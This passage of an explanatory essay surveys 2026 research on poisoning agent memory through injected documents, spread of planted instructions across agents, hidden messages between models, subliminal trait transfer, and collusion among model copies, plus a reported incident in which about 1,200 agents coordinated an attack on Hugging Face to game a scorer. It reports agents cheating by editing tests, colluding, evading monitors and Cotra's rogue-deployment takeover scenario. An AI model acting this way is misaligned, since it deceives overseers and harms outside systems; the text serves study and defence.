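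The episode is weak evidence about models in late 2026, but memory files have made such notes easier to pass on because a later instance no longer has to find them by chance.

### From an untrusted page to a memory entry

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Memory can make the effect last. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where the user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the false preference, which would misdirect every invoice in later sessions, after the email had left the context.

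Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divided this path into three steps: the assistant stores the false memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The attacker could alter only a document that the user asked the assistant to process, and could not see the memory or take part in the later session. The researchers paired 700 false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. Of these, 500 concerned the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner, and 200 concerned actions an agent should take. An automated search produced a wording that worked across many documents.

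| Model | Stored false preferences and beliefs | Stored false instructions for actions | Acted on a retrieved instruction in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Later sessions retrieved the false instructions in 94–98% of related tasks but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. Multiplying the success rates of the three steps gives the approximate chance that the whole attack succeeds. In related tasks, this is 67% for DeepSeek (0.885 × 0.95 × 0.80) and about 4% for Claude (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). When Pulipaka and colleagues measured the whole attack, its success rate ranged from 3% to 66% in related tasks and never exceeded 5% in unrelated ones.

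Claude's advantage came almost entirely from refusing to store the instruction. Once a false memory was stored, Claude acted on it in most related tasks, probably because the memory looked like any other fact about the user. The scaffold also mattered, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software.

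These rates are for a determined attacker. With a much simpler attack, a fake user review added to the document, GPT-5.4 stored only 3% of the false preferences and Claude stored none, though DeepSeek still stored 79%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory 24 times, and Kimi 22 times. But the researchers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the live test shows that the weakness exists in real products but doesn't measure how common it is.

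### What a planted memory does over time

Yang and colleagues followed a planted text through runs of up to 60 sessions. They added it once to the result of a tool call, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, such as banking and travel planning. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and used one of five open-source memory systems. The table's first two result columns come from runs within one kind of work, with a text the researchers had optimised for each memory system. In the runs for the last column, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and the tasks covered four kinds of work.

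| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks that retrieved the planted text | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | The same, with a full memory and mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 93% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | Several levels of memory | 72% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 72% | 21% | 3% |
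| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 93% | 30% | 5% |

Part of the fall in the last column comes from the wider range of tasks. The harmless history also contributed, because a full memory contains more entries that compete for retrieval. On the same mixed tasks, adding the history cut Letta's retrieval rate from 56% to 8%. An almost empty memory is therefore probably the easiest to poison. A low rate per task can still add up. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of the runs that began with a full memory.

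Storing the planted text was not enough to make it dangerous. Graphiti kept the optimised text in every run that used it, but its searches return short facts about how things are related and often left out the instruction. An agent that ignored the text in the session where it arrived could still obey it later. Agents using A-MEM obeyed the optimised text in 19% of runs during that first session and in 44% of later tasks. The other four systems showed the same pattern, so an operator who watched only the session with the suspicious document would miss most of the harm.

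The memory systems also copied the planted text. When an agent retrieves the text and acts on it, the system may record that session as a new entry, which repeats the instruction and looks like a record of normal practice. Depending on the memory system, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting only the original entry would have left the instruction in those sessions.

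### From one agent to others

Other agents can also retrieve the planted entry from a shared store. Suppose each copy reaches m agents, and each agent writes it into another store with probability s, where it again reaches m agents. The number of copies grows if m × s is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. If s is 5%, an entry that reaches ten agents will probably die out, while each copy that reaches a hundred agents produces about five more. These numbers are invented, but they show why an instruction that most agents ignore can still spread through a large system.

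*Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that an idea introduced through one agent spread through small communities of coding agents and drew them away from their assigned work. When the idea was harmful, the agents also discussed converting or "purging" those that had not adopted it. Agents that had picked up the idea from others did this too. Continued conversation helped the idea persist. To study larger, looser networks, the researchers used a deliberately simple chain of agents, which can show that such spread is possible but not how fast it would happen on the internet. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes spread without conversation, in which instructions pass between different agent products through the files those products reload.

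### How well defences work

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways to stop an assistant from storing false memories. A plain warning in the system prompt did little for GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the false preferences. An automatically refined warning reduced the rate to 6.2% or less for all six models, and the researchers found that the models still saved memories when users asked them to. But when the attacker could adapt to the refined warning, Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% and GPT-5.5's from 1.2% to 15.2%, while Claude's and Gemini's stayed at zero. Putting labels around outside text and adding a warning worked well for most models, but DeepSeek still stored 68% of the false preferences. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

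A scaffold can also scan documents before the assistant reads them. Pulipaka and colleagues trained detectors on a model's internal activations as it processed documents. A detector trained on only 125 documents scored a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a harmless one more than 95% of the time.

A detector for poisoned documents would help, but such documents are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, the operator gets about 526 false alarms for every real one. That is tolerable if the detector only blocks memory writes from flagged documents, but not if a person has to investigate each alarm.

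### Messages disguised as ordinary text

Two agents could also hide a message in text that looks harmless, a practice called steganography. For example, one agent could write ordinary travel advice and choose its words so that the other can recover a secret from them, and a person who read every line would not notice the message.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 showing that language models can hide messages in text. Those studies mostly measured whether the whole message arrived, so when it didn't, they couldn't tell whether the writer or the reader had failed. Tailor and colleagues therefore used a separate program to check what was in the text. They gave three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a secret and a rule for hiding it, and collected 7,200 answers.

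The program could recover the secret from 168 answers where the model reading the text had failed. It also found 706 answers, 675 of them written by Gemini, that carried the secret in a pattern the instructions had not specified. A monitor that checks only for the expected pattern could therefore miss a message even if it had the rule.

Some models had more trouble reading hidden secrets than writing them. Given the same 158 texts with one of these unexpected patterns, Gemini recovered 157 secrets, GPT 19 and Claude one. On a different set of 72 texts, an explanation of how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

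A correct answer did not always mean that a model had read the message accurately. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the secret in 58 texts, and Gemini still returned the original secret for 44 of them. It may have inferred the likely word from an imperfect reading. A disguised channel of this kind might pass on a familiar word but corrupt a password or file name.

These experiments show that small models can exchange hidden messages when somebody gives both sides a rule, but not that agents would invent a shared rule themselves or want to. The agents on OpenAI's message board wrote openly.

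*Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) points out that paraphrasing or reformatting a text can destroy a hidden message while preserving the text's apparent meaning. An operator could have a second model reword every note before another agent reads it. But rewording, like compaction, can lose a prohibition or a condition. It also can't safely change code, file names or exact figures, so messages could still be hidden in those.

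### Traits passed on through training data

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through data that has no apparent connection with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

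The effect depends on changing the student's weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation for models that start from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ, and a matrix J maps small changes in the weights to changes in the model's outputs on the number lists. The two models' outputs differ by about Jδ. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement and δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. Learning the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, perhaps including its animal preferences.

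An agent that only opens a file of those numbers isn't trained on them, so its weights stay the same and this mechanism can't pass on the trait. The numbers might still influence its answers while they are in its context, as any text can. Researchers also call such effects "subliminal", as in a paper on "subliminal prompting" that *Model Hypnosis* (2026) cites. Unlike a change in the weights, which affects every later session of that model, an influence through the context ends when the text leaves it.

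Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, the student model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with an empty prompt.

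*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contradicts part of this. It reports transfer in a small model without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights and architectures. However, some of the student models learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which contain much more information than the text in a file.

The evidence on ordinary text is mixed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student model became better at counting letters after training on its teacher's answers to unrelated requests, although it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from another model family did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent between models derived from the same model, but cites a report of transfer between different models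 when the training requests covered many subjects.

If a developer later trains a model on what its agents wrote in a shared store, notes that look harmless could pass a trait to the next version of the same model, even if the developer first removes every explicit mention of the trait.

### State that people cannot read

When agents communicate in text, the sender turns its internal calculations into words and the receiver has to process those words again. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, reviews 18 methods that skip this step by passing on internal numbers, such as the keys and values that a server normally caches or the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for each token. A token can convey at most log₂ V bits, or about 15 to 17, where V is the vocabulary size. Liu estimates that the list for one token has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits, though the receiver may not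 be able to use most of it.

In Zou and colleagues' system, only the last agent writes text. Each earlier agent takes the numbers from the model's last layer, converts them into an input, and feeds them back into the model, for up to 80 steps. The next agent receives the cached keys and values and continues from there.

| Team structure | Accuracy compared with a team that uses text | Reduction in output tokens | Speed |
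|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents in sequence | 2.8% higher | 70.8% | 4 times as fast |
| Specialists and a summariser | 4.6% higher | 83.7% | 4.3 times as fast |

These are averages over nine benchmarks, using small open models. The savings are substantial, but the accuracy gains are less certain. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-8B's sequential team rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem in 30. The paper's headline gain of up to 14.6% is over a single agent, not a team that uses text.

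The state is also bulky. With Llama 3 70B, the model in the earlier example, handing over a 10,000-token context means moving about 3.3 GB, compared with about 40 KB for the same text. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) identifies this as the main communication burden of Zou and colleagues' method and proposes compressing the state. The sender and receiver also need the same model, or models whose internal numbers the system can match. Liu therefore recommends direct sharing for closely linked agents that need speed, and text where people must oversee the exchange or different organisations must work together.

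Unlike an encrypted compacted history, which can be decrypted and read, internal state may have no readable version. Zou and colleagues offer a debugging mode that translates the state into text, but the translation may omit something that affects the receiving agent. The state covers the sending agent's original input as well as its later reasoning, so an instruction planted in that input could influence the receiving agent without appearing in a message that a scanner could check.

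### What operators can do, and what it costs

An operator can start by recording where each memory came from. Ding and colleagues call this provenance, and include an item's source, its date and any changes made to it along the way. A scaffold could then use a memory from a web page to inform an answer but not to authorise a payment. Researchers have begun to propose such systems. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) cites one, MemLineage, which enforces rules based on a memory's lineage.

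Knowing who last wrote a memory entry isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. If an agent acts on a preference planted by a web page and records what it did, the new entry comes from a trusted agent but still depends on the page. A safe system has to label the new entry low-trust too. But if every session loads the whole memory, one low-trust entry makes everything written afterwards low-trust, and the label soon stops being useful. The scaffold therefore has to track which entries actually influenced each new one, which is hard to establish for a language model.

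Narrow access reduces the number of entries that need tracking. An agent that reads outside pages might be barred from writing to memory, while a separate program stores only what the user said. This separation is not enough if the separate program also reads the outside text. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate program write the memories, the rate of stored false preferences fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude. A stricter rule would work better, but the agent would also lose useful facts from documents, such as a deadline in a client's email.

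In the shared workspaces that Pedada and colleagues describe, viewers can use a workspace with their own data but cannot change its base version, while stewards can edit its specifications. This protects the group from most of its members' mistakes, but it concentrates risk in the stewards, because a document that deceives one steward's agent could affect everyone who loads the workspace.

A person can check memories before the agent saves them, as with the background proposals in Gemini CLI. Users are more likely to recognise a false claim about their own preferences than one about a software library. If an agent proposes 20 memories a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, the work takes five minutes a day for one user with one agent, but about 83 hours a day for a company with a thousand agents. People who approve hundreds of routine entries will probably start to approve them without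 reading them.

Expiry limits how long an unnoticed entry can do harm, but it also deletes some correct memories that are rarely needed. A rule like Codex's, which drops unused memories, would keep a planted memory that comes up in every task. Each copy of a memory has a new date, so the system should measure age from the date of the original source, which again requires provenance.

Rollback returns a store to an earlier state. If an operator discovers a planted memory after 40 sessions and the agent saves five entries per session, rolling back also discards about 200 later entries, most of them probably harmless. Removing only the planted memory and everything derived from it would preserve the rest but requires a reliable record of which entries came from which. As with git, neither method undoes actions the agent has already taken outside the store, such as sending an invoice.

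An operator also has to roll back the right store. Pedada and colleagues' platform keeps versions of finished dashboards in git, but a separate database holds the specifications that shape future sessions. If someone planted a false specification, restoring an earlier dashboard would not remove it, and the next session could reproduce the error. Because the platform doesn't keep conversations, the specification's source may also be hard to trace.

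An operator can't isolate and delete a single bad instruction in internal state. The practical remedy is to discard the whole state and restart the agents from the original text without the suspicious document, which is possible only if the scaffold kept that text. If a model has already acquired a trait through training, deleting the files it came from doesn't change the weights, so the developer has to return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it.

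## How far shared stores let separate sessions pursue one plan

Without a shared store, an assistant's conversations can't build on one another. According to the isolation argument, this limits the assistant's influence as a single actor, however many conversations it has. Two influential accounts of AI risk rest on opposite assumptions about whether many instances would act together.

### Two views of many copies

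Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the best-developed case that designers can stop AI systems from joining forces. He points out that a translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the text it is given. Acquiring computers or resisting shutdown would waste effort, and training can remove such waste. Drexler thinks nearly all practical work divides into tasks like this, of limited scope and duration.

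Drexler then considers systems that might try to deceive people anyway. Designers naturally apply one fixed, memory-free system to many separate problems, so it makes what he calls "history-blind, single-move decisions". Such a system can't return a favour, punish an unreliable partner or find out whether an earlier deception worked. The isolation argument is strongest here because it depends on the information the systems receive, not on their good intentions.

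Drexler's argument fits the translation software of 2019 better than agents with memory files and shared task lists. He also wanted designers to combine different systems, including critics that look for each other's errors, so a thousand copies of one model would not meet his standard even if they were isolated.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that developing the first human-level AI system would probably take far more computing power than running it. He estimates that its developer could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Even if the copies were no cleverer than skilled people, they could then outnumber and out-produce their opponents. Competition between companies wouldn't prevent this if their AI systems cooperated with each other.

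Karnofsky openly assumes this cooperation without arguing for it. But his scenario does weaken the isolation argument in one way, because his copies mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, and they can wait without exchanging messages. A shared disposition could be enough to carry them through years of ordinary work, so they would have to coordinate only when they acted.

Acting together would then take a lot of communication. If 300 million copies each wrote one 100-token message a day, they would produce 30 billion tokens, and an instance with a million-token window could read only one in every 30,000 messages. A hierarchy would help. If each coordinator dealt with 15 others, eight levels below the top would be enough to reach every copy, but each level could lose or distort part of an order.

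### What isolated instances can do

Separate sessions can have a combined influence without coordinating. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant each day, 1% of them ask which of two products to buy, and a bias in the weights changes what 2% of those people choose. The bias then redirects 20,000 purchases a day, even though no instance has information about any other.

Isolated instances can also finish a large job if its parts don't depend on each other. Suppose 1,000 instances each choose one of a job's 1,000 parts at random, and somebody collects the results. They complete about 632 parts in the first round, because some instances choose the same part. In the next round, instances again choose from all 1,000 because they don't know which parts are left. Completing every part takes about 7,500 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 if the instances share a list.

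Isolation therefore makes this kind of job about 7.5 times as expensive, which a developer with cheap computing power might accept. But extra attempts don't help if each part depends on the result of the previous one.

### Making the same choice without communicating

Instances of one model may be able to coordinate without a shared store because they tend to make similar choices. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. For example, two people who must name the same number from 1 to 100 often say 1, 50 or 100.

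*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on such problems. It used 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and ran each question 90 times with the options in varying order. Its measure is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If m_j of n players choose option j, this probability is Σm_j(m_j − 1)/(n(n − 1)). For example, if seven of ten players choose one option and three choose another, the probability is 48/90, or 53%.

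When told simply to pick an answer, the models in the main comparison agreed with each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Groups of models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups.

More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Two copies that do this will disagree if different options come first. Identical weights lead to identical choices only when the contexts are similar enough, and instances with different users rarely have similar contexts.

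### Making different choices

A team also has to divide its work, which is harder when its agents are identical. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents had to take all the targets in a shared scene, choosing at the same time and without messages. When they needed to choose different targets, they completed no episodes at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. Giving them fixed public roles as leader and follower made no difference. At a higher temperature, they chose different targets on some steps but were less successful when they needed to agree. Predicting a teammate's choice didn't solve the problem either, because the agent was in effect simulating itself.

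*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two-player games. Copies of a model tend to do well when both benefit from the same action, but they often choose the same action when they need different ones.

A visible difference between the players can help them agree. In another game that Aharon and colleagues used, two players divide discs on a board, and both are penalized for any disc on which they disagree. With ten discs, they could agree on any of 1,024 divisions. If both players assign each disc to whoever is nearest, they agree on all ten without exchanging a message. When the researchers matched GPT-oss-120B's choices with those of human players, the model behaved much like a player following that rule.

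Instances could use task numbers in the same way, with number 417 taking job 417. This works only if somebody has given every instance the same job list and a different number. The failure of the leader and follower roles also suggests that models don't reliably use such differences.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

Copies of a model might also cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under evidential decision theory, a player can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do, and so cooperate. Under causal decision theory, that evidence isn't a reason to cooperate, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

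Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score for how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten choices at each level. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, becoming fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

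Some models treated the similarity score p as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They usually assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if p is above one third. A few models assumed instead that a player who didn't match them would do the opposite. If defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points, the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 71%. Models with the same similarity score can therefore disagree about whether to cooperate.

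Similarity also guarantees less as the group grows. Kundu and colleagues prove that if every pair among n players has similarity b, each player's equilibrium payoff falls short of the payoff from the best common strategy by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs. At 99% similarity, this limit is 1% for two players, about 9% for ten, and practically 100% for a thousand, where it guarantees almost nothing. The tested models also had much more difficulty cooperating with more than one other player.

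Exact copies avoid this problem in theory, but Kundu and colleagues point out that they need the same prompt and surrounding software as well as the same model, and instances working for different users don't have the same prompt. In the experiments, cooperation was more consistent when the models could read each other's answers and reasoning and judge the similarity for themselves, which isolated instances can't do.

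### New facts and changed dates

An instance's choice depends on its weights, its context and chance, so instance B's choice can be written as f(W, C_B, ε_B). A new fact that enters only instance A's context changes none of these inputs, so B's choice can't depend on it, however similar the two instances are.

Suppose training has given every instance of a model a tendency to take some action on 1 March. Any instance that can see the date could act on time without a message from the others. But if one instance discovers on 20 February that 8 March would be better, the others will still act on 1 March. If it has already done a third of the work, the others will repeat it.

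All the copies could learn the new date from a public announcement if they can search the web. But if a copy can also post the announcement, the website is a shared store. Drexler has suggested withholding a common clock from copies, which would make even the original date harder to use. Withholding a clock is practical for a system that checks proofs, but not for an assistant that manages a calendar.

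### Goals over long runs

Of the four parts of a plan, the goal is the one isolated sessions are most likely to share. Training can give every instance a general goal, such as completing its task, and operators can give them all the same specific one. OpenAI's agents were working to satisfy the same scorer before they exchanged any messages.

An agent's goal can change during long work, which researchers call goal drift. In 2025 Arike and colleagues tested this in a stock-trading simulation, where agents were told to pursue one objective but faced pressure to pursue another. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent.

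Newer models mostly resisted the same kind of pressure when Menon and colleagues tested them in 2026. But when the researchers started them from the history of a weaker agent that had drifted from its goal, they often drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A successor that receives a full transcript sees the original instruction alongside many examples of an agent departing from it, and can follow the examples instead. A short statement of the goal may sometimes be a safer handover than a complete history.

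### Reasons, progress and commitments

Separate instances can each work out a reason that follows from facts they all have, but not what a user explained in another conversation or what an experiment showed. A shared store can pass on this information, but also mistakes, as when PHASEONE10841's dossier gave its successor a false belief about the scorer.

Progress is hard to judge in work that has no tests. Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine and charges it $2 a day. The agent orders stock, sets prices and can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished the original version with an average of about $2,200, but its results varied widely. In one run it misjudged when a delivery would arrive, decided the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

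The failures in Vending-Bench had no clear link to when the context filled up, so a larger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them. Later models did better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year, with about $8,000. This shows that one agent can keep a business going over a long simulated period, but not that separate instances could share the work.

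In the AI Village, a public experiment by the organisation Sage, agents have their own computers and share a group chat. In spring 2025 the first four agents chose a charity and raised about $2,000 for it in a month. They clearly pursued a common goal, but the total doesn't show how much the shared chat contributed, because viewers could also talk to the agents and Sage didn't run a comparison group without the chat.

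Commitments depend most on a store, because a later session can't keep a promise it doesn't know about. Other agents also need to see the promise to rely on it. They could see KAM1196A's promise to disable its own target program because it made the promise on OpenAI's message board.

### How consumer assistants separate their users

Consumer assistants now have memory, but their makers keep each account's memory separate. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, ChatGPT could draw on saved memories and earlier chats from the same user's account. Users could also limit a project's memory to conversations within that project, and this limit applied automatically to shared projects.

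Anthropic's documentation from the same year describes a separate memory for each project in Claude. In the business versions of both products, an organisation's administrators could turn memory off for all members, but this control did not combine the members' memories. Shared projects are the main exception to the separation between people, because material one member adds can affect another member's conversation.

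These boundaries limit what ordinary conversations can read, but the company can still use logs to improve a later model if its terms allow this, and a user can copy an answer onto a public website.

### What coordination across users would take

An assistant that serves millions of people would first need a common store that it could write to from separate conversations. Personal memory doesn't provide one. The public web might, if some users let the assistant post and others let it search. Training on the assistant's logs would be much slower.

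The assistant would also need a way to find the right messages. If 100 million conversations each wrote a message every day, no instance could read more than a tiny share of the messages. A search tool can narrow them down, but the writer and reader have to use compatible labels. Identical weights might help, because copies are likely to think of similar labels. OpenAI's agents independently started two message boards on the same day.

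Trust is harder to establish. If one note in 10,000 comes from an impostor, the store receives 10,000 false notes a day. Some agents on OpenAI's board signed their messages, but an instance with no memory would need another private store to keep its secret key between conversations, and anyone who gained access to that store could impersonate the instance.

Finally, each instance would need a reason to act on what it read. The agents on OpenAI's board could get help with their own tasks, but an assistant helping someone write a letter gains nothing from a stranger's project. Drexler's point about bounded tasks is strong here, though it would be weaker if training had given the assistant a general tendency to help other agents, or if every conversation served a goal beyond the user's request.

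Ordinary consumer products aren't designed to supply all four of these. Agents inside one company come closer, because they often share files, search tools, logins and an assigned goal.

### Drexler's conditions in the 2026 incident

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier. His later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds free communication, which wasn't in the 2019 list. Most of the conditions were present when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face:

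| Condition that helps collusion | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 1,200 used the board |
| Collusion can work even if some refuse | Yes, the others could continue the attack |
| Similar participants | Yes, one model ran about 95% of them |
| Free communication | Yes, through Artifactory |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Yes, though agents saw only what others posted |
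| Common knowledge of these conditions | Partly, among agents that read the board |

The incident shows that a company can believe it has isolated its agents when most of the conditions for collusion remain. It therefore doesn't refute Drexler's claim that a suitable design can prevent collusion.

The large number of participants gave little protection. Drexler expects numbers to help because each additional participant might refuse or expose the others. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.5% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would be 0.24%. Wijk and colleagues found no such alert in the agents' transcripts. Some agents said they had no way to raise one. Copies of a model are also likely to make the same decision about whether to try, so a thousand copies may provide much less of a check than a thousand different systems.

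Some critics reject Drexler's approach for much more capable systems, arguing that if such systems would all gain by cooperating, their designers shouldn't expect to trick them into betraying each other. Drexler answers that his critics haven't explained why collusion would survive every possible design, and that he needs only one design that prevents it. This is a good reason to look for such a design, but a company also has to verify that it has built the design correctly.

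### Ajeya Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with Wijk and Greenblatt, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting with a takeover of the AI company itself, the technology newsletter Platformer reported. She compared it with publicly known cases from six months earlier, in which single agents typically cheated by editing tests or opening answer files. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that continued after many of their runs had ended.

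Cotra fears that later agents could create a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running secretly inside the company. They might weaken the systems meant to detect them, bring in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models. At the end of August 2026, Cotra thought that within six months leading agents would probably be capable of establishing a rogue deployment, but she did not predict a takeover in that time.

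The July agents made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Cotra worries that more careful agents would leave less evidence, so this might be the last clear warning. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the attack caused no major damage, but argues that a more critical target with weaker security could have suffered far more.

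The evidence about the agents' motives is a strong objection to treating the incident as a partial takeover. *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before Cotra's essay, describes the attack as a clear case of AI pursuing success at its tasks in ways nobody intended. Nearly all the agents whose reasons the investigators examined wanted information about the scorer, and none of the published evidence shows a plan to control OpenAI. These motives are less reassuring about future incidents, because an agent that wants a high score may also benefit from disabling a monitor or staying active longer.

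Others blame OpenAI's inadequate precautions. The company gave supposedly isolated agents a store they could all write to, and its staff let the evaluation continue after finding the message board. A sandbox with no outside connection would have prevented this attack. But useful agents often need packages, websites and shared files, so companies can't isolate all of them this way.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, which also predates Cotra's essay, questions whether the incidents were new. It argues that many events in the previous nine months could have been warnings but had little effect. This is a fair criticism of the public response, but the investigators' later findings make it a weaker reply to Cotra, because none of the earlier cases she describes involved anything like hundreds of agents dividing up an attack.

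The figure of 50% is the weakest part of her assessment. Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones the agents completed. The July agents also depended on OpenAI to keep them running. When a large share of them stopped early on 12 July, the board preserved their messages but couldn't restart the agents, and the attack lost its main coordinators and soon declined.

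OpenAI kept starting new agents for its own work, and on 19 July some of them used what earlier agents had left in the cache. A plan kept in a shared store still needs running agents to carry it out, and an operator who keeps launching agents with access to the store can unknowingly provide them.
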